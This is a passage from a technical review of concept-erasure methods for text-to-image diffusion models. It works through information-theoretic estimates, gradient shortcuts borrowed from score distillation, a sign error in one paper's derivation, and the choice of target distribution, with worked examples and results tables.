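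Cheng and colleagues write the integral as starting from λ = 0, which is the wrong starting point. In the example, this would cut the squared-gap estimate at x = 2 from 2.16 to 1.11.

### Matching captions and locating words

Researchers have mostly used these estimates to study what a generator has learned, and the squared-gap form works reasonably well for that. In *Interpretable Diffusion*, Kong and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the ARO benchmark, where each question pairs an image with its true caption and one or four altered captions that put the same elements in the wrong order. They took the caption with the largest squared-gap estimate as the model's answer, using 100 noise levels per image. They compared the results with those of OpenCLIP, a separate network that scores how well a picture matches a text, and those of an earlier method that picks the caption with the lowest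 denoising error.

| Test | Squared gap | Lowest denoising error | OpenCLIP | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes of objects | 72.0% | 62.9% | 64.6% | 50% |
| Relations between objects | 69.1% | 50.0% | 51.4% | 50% |
| Word order, COCO captions | 40.1% | 23.5% | 32.8% | 20% |
| Word order, Flickr30k captions | 49.3% | 33.2% | 40.5% | 20% |

For a given image, p(x) doesn't depend on the caption, so the caption with the lowest denoising error also has the highest log ratio, apart from differences in how the methods weight noise levels. The squared gap is in theory the wrong quantity for a single image, yet it did better than denoising error by 9 to 19 percentage points. Its lower variance is a likely reason. But the altered captions reused the contents of the true ones, so the benchmark hardly tested images from which the concept is entirely missing, which is the case that matters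 for erasure.

The estimates can also show which parts of a picture carry the information about a word. A squared error is a sum over positions in the latent array, so the estimate can be split into a map with one value per position. Kong and colleagues tried this on COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs with outlined objects. They measured the *conditional* information, which is what a word adds once the rest of the caption is known, by conditioning both predictions on the rest of the caption.

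Each map's score is its overlap with the true outline of the object, divided by the total area the two cover. The information maps scored 32% to 34%, depending on the number of steps. Maps from the cross-attention layers scored about 35%, and a combination of both scored about 43%. Marking the whole image as the object scored 15%. The information maps fall short partly because the most informative areas don't always match the object's outline. An animal's face is more informative than its flank, and a vapour trail is evidence of an aeroplane but not part of it.

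Conditional information predicted the effect of editing a prompt better than attention did. Kong and colleagues regenerated real photographs with one word missing from the caption and measured how much the picture changed. Removing a word with little conditional information had little effect, even where the attention map highlighted the matching object. For example, removing "bed" from a caption about a woman in a hospital left the bed in place, because the rest of the caption already implied it. Removing a word with a lot of conditional information sometimes changed the whole picture instead of one region, so for such words the maps were a poorer guide to where the change would occur.

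In the COCO tests, each caption described its photograph. Such pairs resemble draws from the joint distribution of images and text, for which the squared-gap estimate has the right average. The tests therefore support using the estimate on images that match their captions, but give much less support for using it to measure a concept's absence.

### Separating unique and shared information

Knowing what each word contributes alone can be useful when two words overlap in meaning. *DiffusionPID* (Zawar, Dewan and colleagues, 2024) splits the information that two words carry about an image into four parts: what only the first provides, what only the second provides, what both provide (*redundancy*), and what appears only when the words occur together (*synergy*). For instance, "bat" and "baseball" have high synergy because together they indicate a piece of sports equipment rather than the animal.

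Redundancy is the part they define first, and the others follow by subtraction. For words y₁ and y₂ it is

r = min[−log p(y₁), −log p(y₂)] − min[−log p(y₁|x), −log p(y₂|x)]

The method builds on Finn and Lizier's split of pointwise information into how surprising a word is before someone sees the image and how surprising it is afterwards. Zawar and colleagues take the base rates p(y₁) and p(y₂) from BERT, a language model that estimates the probability of a hidden word. They then calculate p(y|x) from the base rate and the log ratio.

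One test for gender stereotypes applied the method to Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 50 sampled noise levels. It combined 188 occupations with the words "male" and "female" and measured the redundancy between occupation and gender on a scale from 0 to 1. "Doctor" scored 0.87 with "male" and 0.09 with "female", and "plumber" scored 0.61 and 0.04. "Teacher" scored higher with "female", at 0.42, than with "male", at 0.10. The averages across all occupations were 0.29 for "male" and 0.19 for "female". A similar test with four ethnic groups gave averages from 0.13 for "Black" to 0.26 for "Caucasian".

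These results are plausible because they match familiar stereotypes, but there is no independent measure of redundancy to check them against. The method also has the same problem with single images, because Zawar and colleagues equate the log ratio with the squared-gap estimate. In the bell-curve example, if the concept's base rate is 3%, putting the squared-gap estimate at x = 0 into Bayes' rule gives the concept a "probability" of about 104, whereas the true value is about 0.00002. Cheng and colleagues would need an estimate of p(y|x) that remains valid when the concept is absent before they could use such a split to protect related concepts.

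### Information by noise level

Averaged over the joint distribution of images and features, the squared gap has no such problem, and Pan and colleagues use it in this way to find the noise levels at which a model determines each feature of an image. For a feature Y, such as the class of the object, they prove that the information in a noisy image grows at the rate

dI(Y; z)/dγ = ½ [mmse(γ) − mmse(γ|Y)]

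where mmse(γ|Y) is the error when the denoiser also receives the feature. They list several equivalent forms of this rate, including one with the average squared gap and one with the average squared slope of log p(Y|z). The second form confirms that the squared gap measures a slope, and shows that the average slope nevertheless gives the right amount of information.

Their main experiment used photographs from 485 classes of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. For each photograph they had the class, a mask marking the object's area, and an edge drawing of the object. They added these to the denoiser's input one at a time and measured how much each reduced the error. They repeated the experiment in four spaces: raw pixels, the latent space of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, and two newer latent spaces that draw on image-recognition networks.

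The order in which features appeared depended on the space. In raw pixels, information about the object's area peaked at higher noise than information about its class, so a generator working in pixels determines the object's shape before its class. In the newer latent space built entirely on a recognition network, the class peaked first, at λ = −3.75, then the mask at −2.75 and the edges at −1.75. For data of unit variance, the noise at these peaks is about 43, 16 and 6 times as strong as the signal, so an integral that began at λ = 0 would miss all three peaks.

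The positions of the peaks also show how much the estimates depend on training. In a smaller model of 132 million parameters, the class peak was at −5.00 after 20 passes through the training data and at −3.75 after 40. By 60 passes, all three peaks matched those of a model with 842 million parameters. When the mask was measured before the class, the class peak moved to −4.00 and the mask peak to −3.25, but their order stayed the same. A squared gap measured at one noise level, or with a poorly trained denoiser, may therefore miss much of the information about a concept.

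## Why is the ratio hard to minimise directly?

Scoring a finished image is cheap. The edited model generates an image x from the concept's name, and adding noise turns x into xₜ. The original model then predicts the noise in xₜ with and without the concept's name, and half the squared prediction gap is the image's score at that noise level:

Iₜ = ½ ‖g(xₜ, y)‖²

Cheng and colleagues use this score in place of the log ratio.

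Learning from the score takes much more computing resources. Training needs the gradient, which measures how the score would change if each weight of the edited model changed slightly. The standard way to calculate it is *back-propagation*, which here has to work backwards from the score through the original model's two predictions to the noisy image, then to the clean image, and then through the edited model's sampling steps to the edited model's weights. The original model's weights stay fixed, but the calculation still has to pass through its layers.

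### The cost of a 50-step sampler

Back-propagation through a network needs the network's *activations*, the intermediate results of its layers. They normally stay in memory from the forward pass, which makes the prediction, until the backward pass, which calculates the gradient. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass.

A 50-step sampler runs the edited model 50 times, and each step's output is the next step's input, so the gradient has to be backpropagated through all 50 steps. The table shows the number of passes for one image and one noise level. Classifier-free guidance would double the number of passes through the edited model, because it needs two predictions per step.

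| How to calculate the gradient | Forward passes | Backward passes | Activations in memory at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sampler, storing everything | 52 | 52 | 52 passes |
| Full sampler, recomputing each step | 102 | 52 | at most 2 passes, plus 50 small images |
| One-step image estimate | 3 | 3 | 3 passes |
| One-step image estimate, skipping the original model on the way back | 3 | 1 | 1 pass |

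In total, the first method takes about as much computation as 156 forward passes, and the last about as much as 5. Recomputation saves memory but requires 50 more forward passes. The one-step methods also need a partly denoised image to start from. Running the sampler part of the way to get one takes extra forward passes, but no backward passes or stored activations.

Cheng and colleagues say that back-propagating through both models is impractical for large generators. Their derivation avoids most of this computation in two stages, which correspond to the last two rows of the table.

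### One step instead of fifty

Suppose the edited model's sampler has reached a noisy image x̃ₜ. Removing all the predicted noise at once gives an estimate of the finished image:

x = [x̃ₜ − σₜ ε̂ₑ(x̃ₜ|y)] / aₜ

The gradient then passes through only one step of the edited model. Because x̃ₜ is held fixed, the gradient omits the weights' effect on the earlier steps.

The estimate is often a blur that the full sampler would never produce. In the earlier example with images at +1 and −1, the estimate from a noisy image at 0 is 0, which is not a possible image. Adding noise again before the original model scores the estimate hides some of the blur, but the model is still scoring an image that the edited model would not make.

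### The three factors of the gradient

With the one-step estimate, the chain rule gives the gradient of the score with respect to the edited model's weights, θ, as the average over noise draws of

−σₜ · g(xₜ, y) · [J(xₜ|y) − J(xₜ)] · ∂ε̂ₑ(x̃ₜ|y)/∂θ

The first factor after −σₜ is the prediction gap. The second is the difference between two Jacobians of the original model, one for each of its predictions. The third is the gradient of the edited model's noise prediction with respect to its weights.

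The coefficient −σₜ is the product of aₜ, the scaling applied when noise is added, and −σₜ/aₜ, the scaling in the one-step estimate. Cheng and colleagues write it as w(t) in their main text and show only in the appendix that it is negative.

A *Jacobian* is the table of derivatives of a function's outputs with respect to its inputs. J(xₜ) lists how much a slight change in each number in the noisy image would change each number in the predicted noise. Stable Diffusion 1.5 normally works on latent arrays of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, so this table would have about 268 million entries. Back-propagation can multiply the gap by the Jacobian without writing out the table, but that takes a backward pass through the whole network for each prediction.

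The Jacobian is also unstable at low noise. Predicted noise is −σₜ times the slope of log p(xₜ), so its Jacobian is −σₜ times the curvature of log p(xₜ). Consider a direction in which clean images follow a Gaussian with variance v. The Jacobian multiplies a small change in that direction by

σₜ / (aₜ²v + σₜ²)

At σₜ = 0.1, this is 0.1 for a direction in which images vary freely (v = 1) and 10 for one in which they do not vary (v = 0), a difference of a factor of 100. At σₜ = 0.01, the factor is 10,000. A gradient that contains such a matrix makes very large changes in some directions and hardly any in others. The network also learns to predict the noise, and its training does not directly test how the prediction changes as the noisy image changes.

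### A shortcut from 3D generation

To avoid the Jacobians, Cheng and colleagues borrow a shortcut from *score distillation*, which uses an image generator to make something other than an image. *DreamFusion* (Poole, Jain and colleagues, 2022) introduced score distillation to create 3D objects from text without any 3D training data. It represents each object as a neural radiance field, a small network that stores the colour and density of each point in space. At every update, it renders the object from a random camera position, adds noise to the picture and has Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, predict the noise. It then uses the prediction to adjust the object.

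Poole and colleagues first tried to lower Imagen's ordinary denoising error, ‖ε̂(xₜ|y) − ε‖². Its gradient also has three factors: the error in the predicted noise, the Jacobian of Imagen's prediction and the gradient of the renderer. Minimising this error did not produce realistic pictures, even when they adjusted the pixels directly and left out the 3D object. They got good results when they dropped the Jacobian and used

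[ε̂(xₜ|y) − ε] · ∂x/∂θ

where θ now stands for the object's parameters. This looks arbitrary, but they prove that the shortened expression is the gradient of a KL divergence, weighted over noise levels. The divergence compares noisy copies of the rendered picture with the noisy images that Imagen associates with the prompt.

*Score Jacobian Chaining* (2022) derives a similar update by applying the chain rule to the score, and the Jacobian never appears. The survey *Text-to-3D Shape Generation* (2024) attributes the Jacobian in DreamFusion to starting from the diffusion training loss. Later work such as *Harnessing the Power of Training-Free Techniques in Text-to-2D Generation for Text-to-3D Generation* (2025) still uses the shortened update.

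Cheng and colleagues drop the middle factor in the same way, which leaves

−σₜ · g(xₜ, y) · ∂ε̂ₑ(x̃ₜ|y)/∂θ

However, their middle factor is a difference of two Jacobians, and that makes the omission harder to justify. For a perfect network, a single Jacobian is

J(xₜ) = (1/σₜ) · [identity − (aₜ²/σₜ²) · C(xₜ)]

Here the identity is the matrix that leaves every direction unchanged, and C(xₜ) is the covariance of the clean images that could lie behind xₜ. It measures how uncertain the clean image still is. Where little uncertainty remains, the Jacobian is close to a multiple of the identity, so dropping it mainly changes the size of the update. In the difference, the identity cancels:

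J(xₜ|y) − J(xₜ) = (aₜ²/σₜ³) · [C(xₜ) − C(xₜ|y)]

The remaining quantity is how much the concept's name reduces the uncertainty about the clean image. It can be zero or negative, and dropping it when it is negative reverses the update.

For example, suppose 90% of images equal 0, 5% equal +1 and 5% equal −1, and the concept's name applies to both +1 and −1. The name makes the clean image less certain because it rules out 0, the most common value. With aₜ = 0.8 and σₜ = 0.6, a noisy image at 0.2 has a gap of −0.53 and a Jacobian difference of −2.3. Their product is positive, so the full gradient lowers the squared gap by moving the image down towards 0, where the concept is absent. The shortcut keeps only the gap, which is negative, so it moves the image up towards +1, which contains the concept.

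Dropping the Jacobian worked in DreamFusion because the remaining expression was the gradient of another sensible objective. The same justification could work for erasure if the expression that remains there is also the gradient of a sensible objective.

### The sign of the objective

Cheng and colleagues show that their shortened gradient is proportional to the gradient of

D = E[log (p(xₜ)/p(xₜ|y))], where xₜ is a noisy version of an image from the edited model

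This calculation is correct, but minimising D moves the edited model's images towards the concept. They call D a KL divergence and say that minimising it does the opposite, moving the images towards regions less associated with the concept. D is the average log ratio of the noisy images with its sign reversed, so lowering D raises the ratio and makes the concept more probable. The lowest value D could take is log p(y), which would mean that every noisy image was certain to show the concept.

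Working through a single update leads to the same conclusion. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the minus sign in the shortened expression moves the edited model's prediction in the direction of +g, further towards the concept. The one-step estimate subtracts the predicted noise, so the image moves in the direction of −g. Because the prediction gap is approximately −σₜ ∇ log p(y|xₜ), this makes y more probable.

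DreamFusion provides a practical check. Poole and colleagues use classifier-free guidance, which turns the first factor of their update into

[ε̂(xₜ|y) − ε] + ω · g(xₜ, y)

where ω is the guidance weight. If we write the shortcut for erasure in terms of the image instead of the edited model's prediction, it becomes aₜ · g(xₜ, y) · ∂x/∂θ. This has the same form and the same sign as DreamFusion's guidance term. Poole and colleagues found that a large ω improved their results, and they explain that guidance favours images with a high ratio of conditional to unconditional density. *Mean Shift Distillation for Diffusion Mode Seeking* (2026) likewise describes score distillation as pushing the picture towards what the model considers probable given the prompt. This is the purpose of text-to-3D generation, but erasure needs the opposite.

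For images from the edited model, D is a difference between two divergences, as the average log ratio is. It equals a single KL divergence, KL(p(xₜ) ‖ p(xₜ|y)), only if xₜ comes from p(xₜ), the distribution of the original model's unprompted images with noise added. In that case D doesn't depend on the edited model, so its gradient is zero.

In the earlier example with two bell curves, D starts at −1.05 at the noise level where signal and noise each make up half of the variance. Before training, the edited model's images for the concept's name come from p(x|y). A KL divergence could not have this negative value. If erasure succeeded and the edited model made unprompted images instead, D would rise to 1.66, so minimising D would work against this erasure.

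The final training loss used by Cheng and colleagues does not include this step, and at the start of training the gradient of that loss has the opposite sign, which is correct for erasure. The mistake therefore does not invalidate their experiments, but it does invalidate their derivation of the loss from the squared gap.

Reversing the sign repairs the step. The average log ratio of the noisy images, which is −D, has the gradient

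g(xₜ, y) · ∂ε̂ₑ(x̃ₜ|y)/∂θ

averaged over noise draws. This gradient contains no Jacobian of the original model, so there is nothing to drop. As in *Score Jacobian Chaining*, the Jacobian appears only because of the choice of starting point, which here was the squared gap. Each update costs no more than the last row of the table. The one-step estimate is still only an approximation, though, and the log ratio has no lower bound.

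### What happens without a lower bound

Training normally slows as it approaches a minimum, because the gradient shrinks. The gradient of the log ratio may never shrink, and it can grow after the concept is gone.

In the bell-curve example, the slope of the log ratio at x is 8 − 3x. Suppose we start at x = 2, a typical image of the concept, and subtract 0.1 times the slope from x at each step.

| Steps | Image x | Log ratio | Slope |
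|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.69 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.19 | −5.83 | 7.4 |
| 10 | −6.52 | −123 | 27.6 |

After five steps the image is an ordinary unprompted one, and training should stop. If it continues, the next five steps move the image more than three times as far as the first five did, because the slope of the log ratio is now almost four times as steep as at the start. The image ends up 6.5 standard deviations from the mean of the unprompted images, where the original model would almost never produce one. The log ratio keeps improving throughout, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

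A real generator uses the same weights for every prompt, so ever larger changes to the pictures for "Van Gogh" would also damage pictures for other prompts. The score would also become less reliable, because the original model never learned to denoise images so unlike its training data. An edited model could then get a very low score by exploiting the original model's errors.

Stopping early would help, but someone would have to choose the stopping point using a measure other than the objective. The squared gap cannot fall below zero, but it can be small even for images that plainly show the concept.

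### Training through every step

A bounded objective is possible without the squared gap, and so is back-propagation through the full sampler. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, do both. They begin with the same quantity as Cheng and colleagues, the average log probability of the concept over the edited model's images, and add a term for retention:

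minimise E[log p(y|x)] + β · E[KL(p(x|c) ‖ q(x|c))]

The first average is over images that the edited model generates for the unwanted concept. The second is over neutral prompts c. Here q(x|c) is the edited model's distribution of images for prompt c, and β sets the weight of retention.

The main difference lies in which model supplies the probabilities. In the first term, Zhang and colleagues take p(y|x) from the edited model, so Bayes' rule gives the ratio q(x|y)/q(x). They replace q(x) with the original model's p(x), on the assumption that the edit hardly changes the weights. Apart from a constant, the first term then becomes

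KL(q(x|y) ‖ p(x))

For images the edited model q makes from the concept's name y, the average log ratio in MiM-MU equals KL(q(x|y) ‖ p(x)) minus KL(q(x|y) ‖ p(x|y)), where p is the original model and p(x) is its distribution of images for an empty prompt. The second divergence lets the average fall without limit. Without it, the objective cannot go below zero, and it reaches zero when q(x|y) matches p(x).

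Calculating this divergence would still require image probabilities, so Zhang and colleagues minimise an upper bound. Let F(z, c) be the image that the original model's full sampler makes from starting noise z and prompt c, and let Fₑ(z, c) be the edited model's image. Apart from a common factor, the loss they train is the average of

‖Fₑ(z, y) − F(z, empty)‖² + β ‖Fₑ(z, c) − F(z, c)‖²

When prompted with the concept's name, the edited model should produce the picture that the original model makes from the same starting noise without a prompt. Its pictures for neutral prompts should not change. The original model only supplies target pictures, so training doesn't back-propagate through it.

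The bound is loose. Zhang and colleagues use a deterministic sampler, so to get a finite divergence they assume that each finished image has a little Gaussian noise of variance s². The bound contains the factor 1/(2s²), which grows without limit as s² shrinks. The loss therefore doesn't measure the divergence, although a loss of zero does imply a divergence of zero. The loss is also stricter than the divergence because it requires images to match one by one, not only in their overall distribution.

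The training pictures also depart from the formula. Zhang and colleagues pair each picture of the concept with one from a matching neutral prompt and keep only pairs with similar backgrounds. This is more like redirecting the concept to a substitute than returning to the unprompted distribution.

They limit memory use with *step-wise gradient checkpointing*, the recomputation method in the second row of the table. The forward run stores only the image after each step, and the backward run recomputes each step's activations as needed. They also learn a mask that switches whole neurons on or off, rather than changing individual weights, so there are far fewer parameters to train.

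With these measures, Zhang and colleagues edited FLUX.1-schnell, a 12-billion-parameter generator designed to make an image in one to four steps, on a single H100 graphics processor. Training took 400 updates with four examples each and used 20 prompts for the concept. This shows that end-to-end training is feasible for a large model, but a 50-step sampler would need far more computation per update. Their implementation could not spread the work over several processors, so they could not mask individual weights or fine-tune the model after masking.

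They measured how often detectors still found the concept in the edited model's pictures. The table compares their results with those of the 2023 method of Gandikota and colleagues, which they adapted to FLUX. The last three rows use prompts that tend to get past safety measures.

| Concept and prompts | Original model | Gandikota and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns, knives and drugs | 100% | 78% | 43% |
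| Characters such as Hulk and Superman | 100% | 81% | 10% |
| Art styles | 37% | 4% | 1% |
| Nudity, ordinary prompts | 64% | 22% | 4% |
| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell attack (three versions) | 79–83% | 45–59% | 12–19% |
| Nudity, P4D attack | 47% | 36% | 19% |
| Nudity, prompts from real users | 30% | 23% | 9% |

Small objects were the hardest to remove. The original model already produced few of the art styles, so that test left less to erase.

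Retention was good but not always the best. Zhang and colleagues measured it with the *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of a reference collection and is lower for better images. The original model scored 40.4, and their edited models scored between 41.3 and 44.4. Another method scored slightly better after erasing objects (42.7) and characters (42.1), but detectors still found the concept in about 80% of its images. A third method removed characters almost as well, and detectors found them in only 11% of its images, but its FID rose to 96.5.

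These comparisons don't show how much of the improvement comes from training through the whole sampler. Zhang and colleagues argue that a loss applied at each step would be noisier because it adds up many random estimates, but they ran no experiment that changed only this part. Other choices had large effects. The detection rate for nudity rose from 4% to 28% when pairs weren't selected for similar backgrounds. Masking only the normalisation layers, which rescale activations, also gave 28%, and masking only the attention layers gave 34%.

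## Which images should the model produce instead?

Lowering the log ratio moves the edited model away from the concept, but it doesn't specify what the model should produce instead or when to stop. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, had a similar problem when they tried raising a generator's denoising error on pictures of the unwanted concept. The generated pictures became noisier the longer they trained, and pictures of related concepts got worse too. They concluded that a developer has to decide what the model should make instead, and they let the user name a substitute, such as "cat" for the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat.

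Cheng and colleagues give the same answer for every concept. When the prompt is the concept's name, the edited model should sample from the marginal distribution p(x), as the original model does when the prompt is empty.

### Training towards the empty prompt

The loss that MiM-MU minimises is

E‖ε̂ₑ(xₜ|y) − ε̂(xₜ)‖²,  with xₜ = aₜx + σₜε

where x comes from a fixed set of pictures of the concept. Each update adds noise to one of these pictures. The edited model predicts the noise with the concept's name as the prompt, the original model predicts it with an empty prompt, and the update brings the edited model's prediction closer to the original's. No sampler runs, and back-propagation never enters the original model. An update therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which is less than any of the ways of calculating the score's gradient.

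The gradient of this loss is the average of

2[ε̂ₑ(xₜ|y) − ε̂(xₜ)] · ∂ε̂ₑ(xₜ|y)/∂θ

Before the first update, the edited model is a copy of the original, so the bracket equals the prediction gap g(xₜ, y). Training therefore starts in the direction that lowers the log ratio. As the edited model's prediction approaches the target, the bracket shrinks toward zero and training slows.

Cheng and colleagues equate the loss with a KL divergence between p(x) and q, the edited model's current output for the concept's name. Their proof compares two gradients that agree only before the first update, because one contains the original model's fixed gap and the other contains the shrinking bracket. They also write the divergence in opposite orders in the main text and the appendix. For ideal denoisers, the order determines which pictures training should use. Integrating the loss over noise levels and halving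 it gives KL(p(x) ‖ q) if the pictures come from p(x), and KL(q ‖ p(x)) if they come from q. A fixed set of concept pictures resembles samples from q only at the start of training.

Even with this mismatch, a loss of zero on every noisy image would make q equal to p(x), because noise can turn any picture into any noisy image. But the mismatch may affect how close a real network gets to p(x). In the example with images at +1 and −1, the average squared gap at the noise level used there is about 0.5 for images of the concept and 5.7 for the others. Training on concept pictures therefore mostly corrects the predictions that need the least correction, and the network has to generalise to the rest.

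Results with a similar loss suggest that this is tolerable. Kumari and colleagues normally train on pictures of the substitute, but they also tried training on pictures of the unwanted concept. This worked marginally better for artists' styles and slightly worse for specific characters, where it damaged related concepts more. For Van Gogh, it also stopped the model from producing famous paintings from their titles, which the usual version could still do.

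### Is the marginal the closest independent distribution?

Cheng and colleagues justify choosing p(x) as the target by claiming that it is closer to p(x|y) than any other distribution independent of y. Replacing p(x|y) with p(x) should therefore disturb the model least.

This cannot be right for a single concept, because if "independent" only means that q is one fixed distribution, the closest choice to p(x|y) is p(x|y) itself, with a divergence of zero. Cheng and colleagues define the allowed distributions more narrowly, as those that produce only images for which p(x|y) = p(x). But in the example with three kinds of image, no image has a likelihood ratio of 1, so this definition excludes even p(x).

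The claim becomes true if one distribution q has to replace p(x|y) for every y at once. Averaging over y gives

average of KL(p(x|y) ‖ q) = I(X; Y) + KL(p(x) ‖ q)

This is because log [p(x|y)/q(x)] is the sum of log [p(x|y)/p(x)] and log [p(x)/q(x)]. The average of the first term is the mutual information, which does not depend on q. The average of the second is a KL divergence, which is zero only when q equals p(x).

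However, Cheng and colleagues write the divergence the other way round, as KL(q ‖ p(x|y)). The average of that divergence over y is smallest when

q(x) ∝ exp(average of log p(x|y) over y)

which is a geometric mean of the conditional distributions, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The marginal is their ordinary, arithmetic mean. A geometric mean is small wherever any of its components is very small, so it favours images that are plausible under every prompt. If the example has only two cases, captions that name the style and captions that do not, the geometric mean contains 0.14% paintings in the style, 30% other paintings and 70% photographs. The marginal contains 2%, 28% and 70%. The direction in the paper would thus remove more of the style than the target it is supposed to justify. With thousands of prompts in the average, though, hardly any image is plausible under all of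 them, and the geometric mean may not exist.

The correct version is also limited, because it describes a model that treats all prompts alike, whereas erasure should change the output for only one name.

### A derivation that gives the marginal

One can reach p(x) with a single concept by starting from the original goal, a low average of log p(y|x), and adding a penalty for departing from what the original model makes for the concept's name:

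minimise E[log p(y|x)] + KL(q ‖ p(x|y)), where x comes from q

By Bayes' rule, log p(y|x) equals log p(x|y) − log p(x) + log p(y). The divergence is the average of log q(x) − log p(x|y). In the sum, log p(x|y) cancels, and what remains is

KL(q ‖ p(x)) + log p(y)

This is smallest when q equals p(x), and it cannot fall below log p(y). The derivation uses the divergence in the same direction as Cheng and colleagues.

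Giving the two terms equal weight is a choice, however. If the first term has weight w, the minimum moves to

q(x) ∝ p(x) · p(y|x)^(1−w)

q is the original p(x|y) when w = 0 and the marginal when w = 1. Larger weights remove more of the concept, and information theory gives no reason to prefer w = 1.

The penalty also applies only to the images generated for the concept's name. The hope that images for other prompts will be unaffected depends on the assumption that a smaller change in the output for one prompt needs a less disruptive change in the weights. This is plausible, but neither the paper's argument nor this derivation proves it.

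### Pushing harder than the marginal

Writing η for w − 1 turns the result into

q(x) ∝ p(x) · p(y|x)^(−η)

This is the formula from which Gandikota and colleagues started in 2023 for their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). The original conditional distribution has η = −1, the marginal has η = 0, and ESD's default is η = 1. They too replace p(y|x) with p(x|y)p(y)/p(x). Taking the gradient of the logarithm removes p(y) and gives

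∇ log p(x) − η[∇ log p(x|y) − ∇ log p(x)]

Tweedie's formula turns these scores into noise predictions, so ESD trains the edited model's conditional prediction to match

ε̂(xₜ) − η · g(xₜ, y)

With η = 0, ESD's target is exactly the same as MiM-MU's. MiM-MU is in effect ESD without negative guidance, except that the two methods train on different pictures. ESD uses partly denoised pictures that the edited model itself generates for the concept.

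The two methods minimise the same average of log p(y|x) but use different penalties. A penalty on departures from p(x|y) gives the marginal, p(x), while one on departures from p(x) gives ESD's default target.

A positive η causes several problems. The formula may not define a probability distribution at all, as Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, point out, because dividing by p(y|x) gives enormous weight to images that have nothing to do with the concept. The example with two bell curves is such a case. For η = 1 the formula gives

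q(x) ∝ exp(x² − 8x)

which grows without limit, so the probabilities cannot sum to 1. In that example a distribution exists only for η below 1/3.

Even when the distribution exists, the training target does not exactly correspond to it. The score of noised images from q generally differs from the weighted combination of scores that ESD uses. The two agree for every pair of distributions only when η is −1 or 0.

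Negative guidance also changes the prediction most when the noisy image is least likely to contain the concept. In the example with images at +1 and −1, a noisy image at −0.8 almost certainly lacks the concept. The unconditional prediction puts the clean image at −0.94, close to the true value of −1, but ESD's target with η = 1 puts it at −2.89, far from any real image. At +0.8, where the concept is plainly visible, the same target lowers the estimate only from 0.94 to 0.89.

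*Set You Straight* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same danger in real generators. The early denoising steps determine a picture's layout and the later ones fill in detail, so pushing away from the concept early can steer the sampler away from natural images altogether. In the paper's experiments, erasing "cat" with ESD often produced images with artefacts.

Li and colleagues' remedy is to guide the picture towards the concept at first and away from it later, using a negative η at high noise and a positive η at low noise. In a 50-step sampler, changing direction at an intermediate point turned a doctor into a model or a man into a woman while the picture stayed natural. Changing too early destroyed the structure, and changing too late altered only fine details. Training with negative guidance only at the later steps was not enough, because the early predictions changed as well.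 They suspect this happens because all steps share the same weights.

Classifier-free guidance makes the problem worse. Suppose that the edited model's unconditional prediction is still the original one. A user who samples with guidance weight α then gets

ε̂(xₜ) + α[ε̂ₑ(xₜ|y) − ε̂(xₜ)] = ε̂(xₜ) − αη · g(xₜ, y)

At a common default guidance scale of α = 7.5, a model trained with η = 1 behaves as if η were 7.5. The marginal (η = 0) is the only member of the family that guidance leaves unchanged, because 7.5 times zero is still zero. This is a better practical reason to choose the marginal than its supposed closeness to p(x|y).

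### Removing the concept and nothing else

If the aim is to take away the images that show the concept and keep the rest in their old proportions, the natural target is p(x|not y), the distribution of unprompted images that do not fit the concept's name. By Bayes' rule,

p(x|not y) ∝ p(x) · [1 − p(y|x)]

An image that certainly shows the concept gets zero probability, and an unrelated image keeps nearly all its weight. The weighting involves no division by a small number, so the distribution exists unless every image certainly shows the concept.

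Koulischer and colleagues derive the matching noise prediction. Differentiating log [1 − p(y|xₜ)] gives

ε̂(xₜ) − [p(y|xₜ)/(1 − p(y|xₜ))] · g(xₜ, y)

This is negative guidance whose strength depends on the noisy image. The strength is nearly zero when the concept is improbable and grows without limit as the concept becomes certain. In the example with images at +1 and −1, the strength is 0.03 for a noisy image at −0.8 and 35 for one at +0.8, and the estimate of the clean image is exactly −1 in both cases. For a perfect network, the formula holds at every noise level.

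It is hard to apply because it requires p(y|xₜ) itself, which depends on the base rate p(y) as well as the likelihood ratio. Cheng and colleagues could ignore the base rate. Koulischer and colleagues assume a starting value for the probability and update it at each denoising step, which adds little computation. In a one-dimensional test where the exact probability was known, their method reproduced the desired distribution and ordinary negative guidance failed completely, although they warn that the difference may be smaller in many dimensions. They report better safety and image quality than with constant negative guidance when they removed classes from two collections of small images, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

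Their method works at generation time and does not change the weights, so it is not concept erasure in the sense used here. One could in principle fine-tune a model towards the same prediction, but errors in the estimate of p(y|xₜ) would become part of the weights.

### Choosing a substitute

Kumari and colleagues replace the concept with a broader or similar one, which they call the *anchor*. For an anchor c, they want q to match p(x|c). They generate 1,000 pictures from 200 prompts containing the anchor, such as "photo of a cat", and insert the unwanted name into each prompt to make a matching one, such as "photo of a Grumpy Cat". Training moves the model's prediction for the prompt with the unwanted name towards its prediction for the anchor prompt. To save memory, they compute the anchor prediction with the model being trained and block the gradient through that prediction. An extra loss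 on the anchor pictures helps preserve the anchor. Editing takes about five minutes per concept.

A substitute keeps the context of the request, so someone who asks for olive trees in the style of Van Gogh gets an ordinary painting of olive trees. How broad the substitute is also seems to matter fairly little, since both "British Shorthair cat" and "Felidae", the cat family, worked for Grumpy Cat, though this is one favourable case. Li and colleagues show that replacing "cat" with "forest" gave acceptable pictures for simple prompts but incoherent ones for complex prompts. It isn't clear what a good substitute for "nudity" or "violence" would be.

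### The targets compared

The example with three kinds of image shows how much each target removes and its drawbacks. The row for a substitute assumes that the anchor is "painting" and applies to all paintings and nothing else.

| Target for the concept's name | Paintings in the style | Other paintings | Photographs | Average p(y\|x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditional, η = −1 | 56% | 42% | 2% | 0.556 |
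| Substitute "painting" | 6.7% | 93.3% | 0% | 0.110 |
| Marginal, η = 0 | 2% | 28% | 70% | 0.034 |
| p(x\|not y) | 0.1% | 27.5% | 72.4% | 0.015 |
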